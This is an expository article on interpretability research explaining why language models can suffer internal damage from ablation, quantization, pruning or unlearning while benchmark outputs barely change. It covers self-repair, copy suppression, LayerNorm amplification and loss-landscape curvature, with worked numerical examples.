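# Why capable models can hide internal damage behind nearly unchanged outputs

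## What does it mean for a model to be damaged inside and look unchanged outside?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Engineers and researchers often alter a model after training. They round its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, delete parts of it, retrain it to remove some piece of knowledge, or temporarily switch off one part to find out what it does. They judge the result mostly by output-level metrics, which are measurements of what the model produces, such as its benchmark score or its next-token probabilities.

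Internal damage is the loss or distortion of a computation or stored feature inside a model, whether or not the output changes. A model can suffer a good deal of it while its benchmark scores barely change. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores measure only the loss that remains at the output, after any compensation by the rest of the network. Understanding how this happens requires a rough picture of how a model turns text into a prediction.

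### From text to logits

Most of today's language models are transformers, which first turn each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors that each layer reads from and adds to. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which calls the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it.

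Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. An MLP layer works on each token's stream separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Heads, attention layers and MLP layers are all called components.

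After the last layer, the model rescales the final token's stream and multiplies it by one more matrix, the unembedding. This yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each component's share of a logit is easy to read off. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified,

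$$\text{logit}(w) = \sum_c f^c(x)\cdot u_w + x\cdot u_w ,$$

where $f^c(x)$ is what component $c$ writes at the last position, $x$ is the last token's starting vector and $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding for token $w$. The rescaling step complicates this a little, since it depends on the whole sum. Researchers get around that by fixing the scale at its value in the intact run.

This additive design suggests why a transformer can keep working when part of it is damaged. If a component writes nothing to the residual stream, the next layer still receives the stream, minus that component's term, and later components compute from what remains.

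### The Mary and John prompt

Several of the experiments on hidden damage use the same small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they studied how GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, performs it.

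Their main measure was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such prompts it averaged 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the correct name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of $d$ makes the correct name $e^d$ times as probable as the wrong one, so 3.56 corresponds to a factor of about 35. (The correct name's average probability was only 49%, since other words can follow "gave a drink to" as well.)

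*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits, because the effects of most interventions add up on that scale. Probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and flatten them elsewhere. Suppose that damage lowers the logit difference between the correct name and the other name by 2, and that these are the only two possible answers. If the difference was 6 before the damage, the probability of the correct name falls from 99.8% to 98.2%, which hardly anyone would notice. If the difference was 1, the probability falls from 73% to 27%, and the model now favors the wrong name.

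### Four ways to alter a model

In ablation, the diagnostic method, the researcher replaces a component's output during a run and checks how this affects the prediction, leaving the weights unchanged. A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt.

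Zero is a rather arbitrary replacement value. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a built-in offset, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, so that a head's replacement output still indicated that a name belonged there, but no longer which name. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across prompts and keep the model closer to its usual range of activations.

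The choice of replacement values can change the result a lot. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time before ablation. Accuracy fell to 50% when they replaced the neurons' values with means, to 48% with zeros, and to between 18% and 27% with values resampled from random or machine-generated text. *Through the Looking Glass* reports a test that kept only a small set of components and replaced all the others. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values.

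*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all ablations on one scale, where +1 is a component's intact signal, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the signal it would carry if the opposite answer were correct. Zeros, means and resampled values land at different points on that scale, and researchers usually don't check where. A value resampled from a prompt with the opposite answer removes evidence for the right answer and also adds evidence for the wrong one. The effect of removing a head is therefore well defined only when the replacement is specified.

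Pruning and quantization permanently alter a model to compress it. Pruning sets weights, heads or whole layers to zero, or removes them. Pruning a head is arithmetically the same as zero-ablating it everywhere, but engineers who prune hope that nothing will change, while researchers ablate to learn from what does. Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits, which rounds them. Four bits allow only 16 distinct values, so if these are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2.

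Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, the forget set, while keeping its behaviour on the rest, the retain set. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) notes that such retraining costs too much for a large model, so most studies rely on proxies such as accuracy on the two sets.

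Random noise means small random numbers that a researcher adds to a model's weights or activations. It is mostly useful as a comparison, because it disturbs the model without any design. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares eight kinds of compression with Gaussian noise on the weights for this reason.

### Direct effect and total effect

Ablating a component can answer two different questions. One is how much the component itself was writing towards the correct token. The other is how much worse off the whole model is without it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrowed the terms for these from the theory of causal inference. Let $Y$ be the output, for instance the logit difference, let $z'$ be the replacement value for a component $Z$, and let $M$ stand for all the other components. Then

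$$\text{total effect} = Y(Z = z') - Y, \qquad \text{direct effect} = Y(Z = z',\ M \text{ held at its intact values}) - Y .$$

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference for the Mary and John prompt. Heads B and C come later in the network than head A, and C lowers the correct name's score, as some heads in GPT-2 small do.

| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | A set to zero, the rest held fixed | A set to zero, the rest free to respond |
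|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Head C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Logit difference | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Head A has a direct effect of 2.0 logits in magnitude but a total effect of only 0.6, because heads B and C make up the other 1.4 when A is removed. B adds more and C subtracts less, a response researchers call self-repair. Someone who saw only the last row of the last column would conclude that A hardly matters, although it supplied two thirds of the original margin.

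Real models show gaps of this size. Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia-410M, a small research model, by rounding the weights of ten heads to 4 bits. These heads retrieve the correct name in the IOI task. Their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54, so about two thirds of the loss did not reach the output. The rounding was deliberately crude, so the numbers illustrate compensation but are weak evidence of how well a properly tuned compression tool would do.

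The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. An early layer may contribute almost nothing directly to the answer but still have a large total effect, because later components depend on what it computes. McGrath and colleagues found that the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. They had expected the opposite, since removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt the components that depend on it.

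### Output-level metrics from coarse to fine

Damage inside a model can go unnoticed because the network compensates for it. The damage can also affect the output but be missed when people summarise that output.

Benchmark accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right, is the coarsest of the common metrics. It doesn't measure how confident the model was, and gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the actual next tokens of some text, so lower is better. Because it is an average, it can also hide changes that offset each other. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its perplexity on them is 2.5. If an altered copy gives both tokens 0.4, its perplexity is also 2.5, although both probabilities have changed by a factor of two.

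Comparing answers question by question reveals changes that cancel out in the accuracy score. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) count "flips", the answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right between the original model and its altered copy. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its copy loses seven of those and gains seven others, accuracy stays at 70% while 14% of the answers have flipped. In their tests of six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

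Finer still is a comparison of the full next-token probabilities, position by position. With $p$ for the original model's distribution and $q$ for the altered one's, the two usual measures are

$$\text{KL divergence} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \text{total variation} = \tfrac12\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)| .$$

Both measures are zero only if the distributions are identical. Total variation is easier to interpret because it is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. In 802 altered copies of 19 open models, Felicio found that the share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average total variation of 0.05 thus means that the most probable token changes at roughly five in every hundred positions.

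Finer measures are not better for every purpose. Accuracy and perplexity measure a model's own performance, whereas flips, KL divergence and total variation measure its distance from the original, and a model can move away from the original without getting worse. Felicio reports two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence from the original on a set of mathematics problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens, although one had lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other had gained 4.8. Good perplexity doesn't rule out damage either. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) cites earlier work by Jaiswal and colleagues in which pruned and quantized models kept their perplexity but lost abilities on downstream tasks.

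### Two mismatches

All of these metrics, even the most fine-grained, measure only the output. Someone who uses them to infer the state of the internals can make two opposite errors.

A model can lose internal function while its outputs barely change, as when heads in Pythia-410M were rounded and other parts of the model made up for most of their lost contribution. Unlearning is the main example of the reverse, in which outputs degrade but the internals survive. Xu and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, and accuracy on the forget set fell. For two of the methods, a single round of fine-tuning on that set brought accuracy back to about 77%, against 78.9% originally. Fine-tuning on the retain set or even on unrelated text also restored performance, though more slowly, which suggests that the model was not just learning the material again.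 Comparisons of the models' activations support the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues argue that small changes close to the logits can wreck the scores while the features in earlier layers remain intact.

The consequences differ by field. Researchers looking for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a behaviour, often ablate a component to test whether it is necessary. If the rest of the network compensates, a component that contributes heavily to the behaviour can look dispensable. In unlearning, a developer may declare private or hazardous material gone when the model has merely stopped producing it. And a customer who pays for one model may receive a cheaper, altered copy whose answers look much the same. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) could detect 4-bit quantization almost without error, but they needed about 300 output tokens and a trusted copy running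 with the same random seed. Two tokens were enough when the provider also supplied compressed records of the model's internal activations.

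## What do the remaining parts do when one part is removed?

After an ablation in a real model, some later components add more to the correct token's score and others subtract less, as heads B and C did in the invented example. The rescaling step before the unembedding can also contribute to the repair, without involving any component, by amplifying whatever is left in the stream.

### The Hydra effect

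McGrath and colleagues looked for repair in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, built like DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured how much each layer contributed directly to the model's top answer. Then they ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts, and measured the contributions again.

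Outside the last layers, a layer's direct effect was a poor guide to the total effect of ablating it, which was usually smaller. The second set of recordings shows that later layers accounted for the difference. With attention layer 18 ablated, attention layer 20 promoted the answer substantially more than in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the score of the leading answer, which the researchers call erasure. They lowered it less when an attention layer that had promoted that answer was ablated.

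Two toy functions separate these responses. Suppose a component writes $x$, the rest of the network adds $f$, and the output is $y = x + f$. In the intact model $x$ equals some value $a$, and ablation sets it to 0. Then either of the following keeps the output constant:

$$f = -x \;\;\text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = a \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \;\;\text{(self-repair)}.$$

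With erasure, the output is 0 before and after removing the component, because the network was already cancelling its contribution. With self-repair, the output is $a$ both times, because a substitute switches on after the removal. The total effect is zero in both cases, so measuring it can't distinguish erasure from self-repair.

Erasure in real models is partial. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a later component that writes $-0.7x$, which leaves a net contribution of $0.3x$. Ablating the first component removes both terms, and the output falls by only $0.3x$. The usual bookkeeping counts the other $0.7x$ as repair, although no part of the network had to detect a loss. (Researchers use "self-repair" for both cases, and so does the rest of this discussion.)

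McGrath and colleagues measured compensation across the whole dataset by adding up the changes in all later layers' direct effects and comparing the sum with what the ablated layer had contributed. For attention layers past layer 13, a regression of one on the other had a slope below 1, so the later layers did not fully make up the loss. They restored about 70% of it for the middle layers, where the responses were strongest. For layer 23, the regression explained 92% of the variance, which measures how predictable the response was rather than how much of the loss was restored. If later layers always made up exactly half of the loss, the regression would explain 100% of the variance, but half of the loss would still reach the output.

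The kind of compensation depends on the depth of the ablated layer. Later attention layers account for more of the compensation when the ablated layer is early. By layer 23, nearly all of it comes from MLP layers erasing less than they normally do. The very last layers have little after them that could compensate. The experiment leaves open whether the attention layer that takes over also supplies the features that the ablated layer would have passed on to other layers, or replaces only its effect on the final logit.

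### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a small part of what a language model sees. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens from The Pile, the corpus on which the model was trained. Their measure is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

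where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. After the loss of a helpful head the measure can also be negative, which means that later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call that downstream breakage and leave it aside.

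A head writes strongly towards the correct token on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text would mostly reflect cases where the head contributes little. Rushing and Nanda therefore analysed only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. They found repair for many heads in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablation still caused a small but noticeable drop.

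Repair was also very uneven. For the same head in Pythia-410M, it was close to zero on some tokens and larger than the head's original contribution on others, so removing the head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. Another head in that model had sizeable direct effects, but they had no clear relation to the drop after ablation. Some of this variation may come from the replacement values, which Rushing and Nanda drew from unrelated text and which McGrath and colleagues also found noisy. The 70% figure describes whole layers of one model on factual prompts, so it can't be assumed to hold for single heads on other text.

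### Amplification by the final rescaling

Rushing and Nanda found repair even after removing a head from the last attention layer of Pythia models, where no later attention or MLP layer could have caused it. In these models, the attention and MLP layers at the same depth read the same stream in parallel, so only the final rescaling, called LayerNorm, and the unembedding follow that head.

Leaving aside some fixed linear steps, LayerNorm divides the stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. (RMSNorm, which many newer models use, has the same effect here.) Write $r$ for the final stream and $u_w$ for the unembedding vector of the correct token, so that $\text{logit} = r\cdot u_w/S$. Ablating a head in the last layer changes the stream by some vector $\Delta h$ and the scale to $S'$. The new logit is

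$$\frac{(r+\Delta h)\cdot u_w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{r\cdot u_w}{S} + \frac{\Delta h\cdot u_w}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right),$$

because direct effects use the original scale. Subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 10, removing the head lowers it by 0.5 before rescaling, and the stream shrinks enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $0.02 \times 10 = 0.20$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets nearly two fifths of the loss. If the logit were 2, it would fall by 0.47. This kind of repair is strongest for tokens to which the rest of the network already gives high logits.

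This compensation requires the residual stream to get shorter when a head's output is removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it usually does because components tend to write in similar directions. A head that strongly promotes the correct token writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the sum, and an unrelated replacement doesn't lengthen it again. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the stream's scale fell on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Zeroing the output of another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been promoting the token.

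LayerNorm's share of all repair is hard to measure. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, but they had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100% because the averages were otherwise extreme. They describe the number as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

Other setups give smaller shares. In GPT-2 XL on the Mary and John task, Gupta and colleagues found that normalization never restored more than 0.21 logits and slightly added to the harm once they had ablated more than about 140 heads. They measured a logit difference of four to five, and the first term of the formula is smaller when the starting value is smaller. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to renormalization. They swapped a signal for its opposite instead of deleting it, which doesn't necessarily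 shorten the stream. They also point out that rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it can't explain the many reversals they observed, in which a component that had opposed the answer came to support it. LayerNorm repair is real, but its size depends heavily on the ablation and on the quantity the researcher tracks.

### Neurons and heads that subtract less

McGrath and colleagues found erasure in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. When they ablated a head just before that layer in Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most on a given prediction had usually been lowering the correct token's score, and after the ablation it lowered the score less. They call this anti-erasure. It occurred even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised that score.

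A few neurons can provide much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the strongest repairing neuron restored at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. In the Pythia-160M test, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out, so the few strong neurons explain only part of the repair.

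Attention heads can do the same thing, and the mechanism is known in detail for one of them. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come again, since words that have appeared once often reappear. The head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers ablated everything the head does except this behaviour, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text remained.

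Copy suppression produces repair by itself, because heads that suppress the token the model is already predicting do so less when that prediction weakens. On the Mary and John task, several heads copy "Mary" to the output, and the suppressing heads push "Mary" down a little. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main copying heads and found that two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the resulting change in later heads' contributions. Other later heads, called backup heads, began to copy the name themselves.

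Heads that suppress tokens also compensate for one another. If head 7 in layer 10 stops lowering a token's score, the token is still strongly predicted one layer later, and a second suppressing head there lowers its score more than usual, restoring some of the lost suppression.

Researchers only partly understand what the later heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues edited the copying heads' output before it reached the later heads, removing the part that points directly towards the logit of the correct name. This had little effect on most backup heads, so they must react to some other part of the output, which remains unidentified. Even the suppressing heads depend on more than the prediction itself.

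When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression contributed 0.32 of this, all other heads and MLP layers together contributed 0.51, and normalization contributed the remaining 0.14. The suppressing heads were subtracting only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so they can't contribute more than that unless they begin to promote the name.

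Adding up contributions shows where the change occurred but doesn't prove that the change protected the output. To test whether it did, Gupta and colleagues froze the responding heads at their values from the intact model. In Pythia-410M, they removed 0.80 logits of retrieval, and the margin between the two names rose by 0.07 when every head was free to respond. The margin fell by 0.08 when they froze the main backup heads, and by 0.73, close to the full loss, when they froze the suppressing heads too. Copy suppression was unusually strong in this small model, and the larger Pythia models restored less.

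### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what researchers have called repair looks more like the first toy function than the second, in which a component sits idle until another is removed. Words like "backup" and "repair" suggest the second.

They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters factual statements to judge as true or false, in pairs that differ only in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then moved the signal in these core neurons along their ablation scale, from +1 (intact) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much the verdict depended on each of 81 later units, mostly single neurons. A unit that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat for a while and then jump. A unit that always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength should trace a straight line,

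$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, $E$ is the unit's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and a negative $\gamma$ means opposition.

Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the contributions at core-signal strengths of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the two half-strengths to within a median of 9% of each unit's range. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B, for example, lowered the correct verdict by 2.1 logits in the intact model and raised it by about 1.1 when the core signal was fully reversed. A neuron that opposes the core will help the correct verdict whenever the core pushes toward the wrong one, which can look like a response to the damage.

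A unit's slope also tended to be larger in magnitude when its input weights better matched the direction in which the core writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match did not predict the slope's sign.

The same description fits several older results. McGrath and colleagues noted that the responses in their model were approximately linear. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name while the main heads are copying it, so the main heads suppress them in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten later heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Seven of them responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

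Still, five points within the tested range can't distinguish a line from some other smooth curve, and beyond full reversal the response levels off. The 81 units were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the 52-to-16 split is weak evidence about neurons in general. Nor does this evidence establish that one mechanism explains self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that the neurons doing the repair on ordinary text change from prompt to prompt, and a single true-or-false task can't show whether fixed slopes would account for that. The experiment does show that a large response after ablation need not involve anything that was inactive before.

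### Corrections between adjacent layers

If components routinely oppose one another, the opposition should be visible in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, counting an attention layer and the MLP layer after it as one layer. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites.

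In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average cosine similarity between the vectors written by neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. The cosine between random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, would rarely differ from zero by more than 0.03. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each network. In OLMo 7B it was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learns it.

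The correction changes with the previous layer's contribution. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution in the input to the next layer, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and the opposition grew almost linearly with the scaling. When they removed the contribution, the cosine became positive in some layers, so the next layer wrote part of what the missing one would have written. This resembles repair after ablation, although they caution that a separate mechanism may cause it.

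The correction is also selective. In the directions where a layer wrote most strongly, the next layer tended either to cancel the content completely or to increase it by about half. Patrawala and colleagues propose, but did not test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For instance, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might delete the wrong ones.

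Adjacent-layer correction can't be the general cause of self-repair, because it is absent in GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads. It also peaks earlier in the network than the repair that Rushing and Nanda measured. But it does make repair easier to understand, because later layers in most of these models already respond to the strength of the previous layer's output. Part of their normal output cancels some of what the previous layer wrote, and this part shrinks when the previous layer writes less.

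### Recovery from corrupted prompts

Models can also give the right answer when the damage is in the prompt. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP layers only on clean arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some numbers corrupted. The larger model, which had ten layers, still predicted the next number correctly half the time when 40% of the positions were corrupted.

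To locate the recovery, Garg and Beck ran the corrupted sequence and restored the clean activations one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring clean positions had the larger effect, and towards the last layers nearly all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift on questions with misspelled or replaced words.

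No single layer's heads seemed essential. Removing half or even all of the heads in one layer of the ten-layer model left accuracy on corrupted sequences close to its previous level, though this result is averaged over layers, so one layer could have mattered more than the others. When recovery failed, the final activations were far from those of the clean run, with a cosine similarity of about 0.4 instead of 0.95. The downstream response to the corruption was also much less linear in these cases.

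Garg and Beck call this problem related to repair after ablation but distinct from it. That seems right, because every step in a long arithmetic sequence follows the same rule, so a model can infer the rule from the intact numbers without replacing any lost computation. The pretrained models' training text presumably also contained many typing errors. But the result does show that a residual stream can start out wrong at many positions and still lead to the right answer, even in models not trained for this.

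### Why a model would have this ability

Ordinary training never deletes an attention head, so the ability to cope with losing one seems to waste parameters. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, could explain this ability because it rewards redundancy. Wang and colleagues suggested this explanation when they found backup heads in GPT-2 small. But dropout is not necessary for repair, although it could still strengthen it. McGrath and colleagues observed repair in a model trained without any dropout, and McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models that were also trained without it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the repair of one name-copying head increased during fine-tuning on the Mary and John task. It suggests dropout and additional backup heads as the reason but tests neither.

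McGrath and colleagues conjecture that if training updates occasionally break a component, a network that tolerates such failures would have an advantage. They call this natural dropout, and it remains unconfirmed.

A third explanation, which has the best support for at least some of the mechanisms, is that repair is a by-product of computations that are useful in the intact model. LayerNorm repair follows from the arithmetic of rescaling. Copy suppression improves GPT-2 small's predictions on ordinary text, and removing the direct effect of head 7 in layer 10 turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues suggest that training may produce such heads to curb overconfidence or to undo naive copying by earlier heads, but they haven't tested either reason.

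Chat training probably doesn't create the opposing units, since Ahmad and colleagues found the same units in the base versions of their four models, before instruction tuning. The main ones restored a larger share of the lost verdict in the base versions than in the tuned ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, they restored 22 to 27% before tuning and 9 to 10% after.

The most general proposal, the iterative inference hypothesis, holds that each layer slightly improves a running guess, so if one layer fails to make a needed correction, a later layer can still reduce the error. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues argued in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) that residual networks, image classifiers whose layers also add to a running sum, tend to move their features in the direction that lowers the loss. They found that the first few layers mostly build representations and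 the later ones refine them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) similarly reports that in language models, the update at every layer pointed at least partly in a loss-reducing direction 95% of the time or more. That fits the hypothesis, but it would also be true of a network in which each layer did a specialised job that no other layer could take over.

Rushing and Nanda provide more specific evidence. In GPT-2 medium, they added a head's own output back into the stream that the head reads, and the head then wrote less, in proportion to how much they had added. We would expect this if the head responds to whether its output is already in the stream. Backup heads in GPT-2 also copy names on some ordinary text with nothing ablated, and they start to do so on the Mary and John task if they receive the stream that the earlier copying heads read. So these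 later heads can copy names, but the earlier heads have normally done so already.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that in transformers that make predictions from tables of data, later layers compensated for the loss of a middle or late layer but not an early one, which matches the division of labour in image classifiers. A model that applied one layer repeatedly also performed about as well as one with six separate layers. This is strong evidence that these small models work by iteration, but weaker evidence that large language models do, because their layers do far more varied work.

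Rushing and Nanda also list observations against the hypothesis. Heads that look up the previous token, and induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, don't seem to benefit from repair, although this is only an informal impression. Some tasks depend on a chain of heads, each using the output of the one before, and a later layer can't simply redo a missing early step. Iterative inference is thus a plausible account of the later layers, where many components can promote the same token, but it doesn't explain well the steps that only a few heads can perform.

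## Why can weights be deleted, rounded or shaken with so little effect?

A model can also tolerate damage without later components compensating for it, because many changes to its weights hardly affect what it computes. Much of this tolerance comes from the shape of the loss around the trained weights, and some comes from the residual stream, which carries information past a missing layer.

### Flat and steep directions

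The loss $L$ is the number that training tries to minimise. For a language model, it is the average negative log-probability of the actual next token. It depends on all $d$ weights of the model, which together form a vector $w$. If someone adds a small change $\varepsilon$ to the weights, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L(w+\varepsilon) - L(w) \approx g^{\top}\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon .$$

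The gradient $g$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian $H$ is the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly those slopes change. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the curvature matters:

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon .$$

In a model with two weights and the loss $L = \tfrac12(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is a minimum, such as (0.5, 0.5). Moving the weights from there by (+0.3, −0.3) keeps the sum at 1 and leaves the loss at 0. Moving them by (+0.3, +0.3) instead raises the sum to 1.6 and the loss to $\tfrac12 \times 0.6^2 = 0.18$. The two moves are equally long, but the first follows a flat direction of the loss and the second follows a steep one.

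Random noise goes partly in each. Suppose that each weight receives independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The products $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ of different weights' noise then average to zero, the squares average to $\sigma^2$, and the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] \approx \tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. It also equals the sum of the curvatures along $d$ perpendicular directions, the eigenvalues of $H$. In the example these are 2 and 0, so noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ costs 0.09 on average, halfway between the two moves.

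In a model with billions of weights, a change in the worst direction can raise the loss far more than one in a typical direction. Random noise has a squared length of about $d\sigma^2$, spread over all directions. A change of the same length entirely along the steepest direction raises the loss by $\tfrac12 d\sigma^2\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines sharpness as this eigenvalue. The worst change therefore raises the loss $d\,\lambda_{\max}/\mathrm{tr}(H)$ times as much as the average random one. If a model had a million weights, with a curvature of 1 in a thousand directions and 0 in the rest, that ratio would be 1,000.

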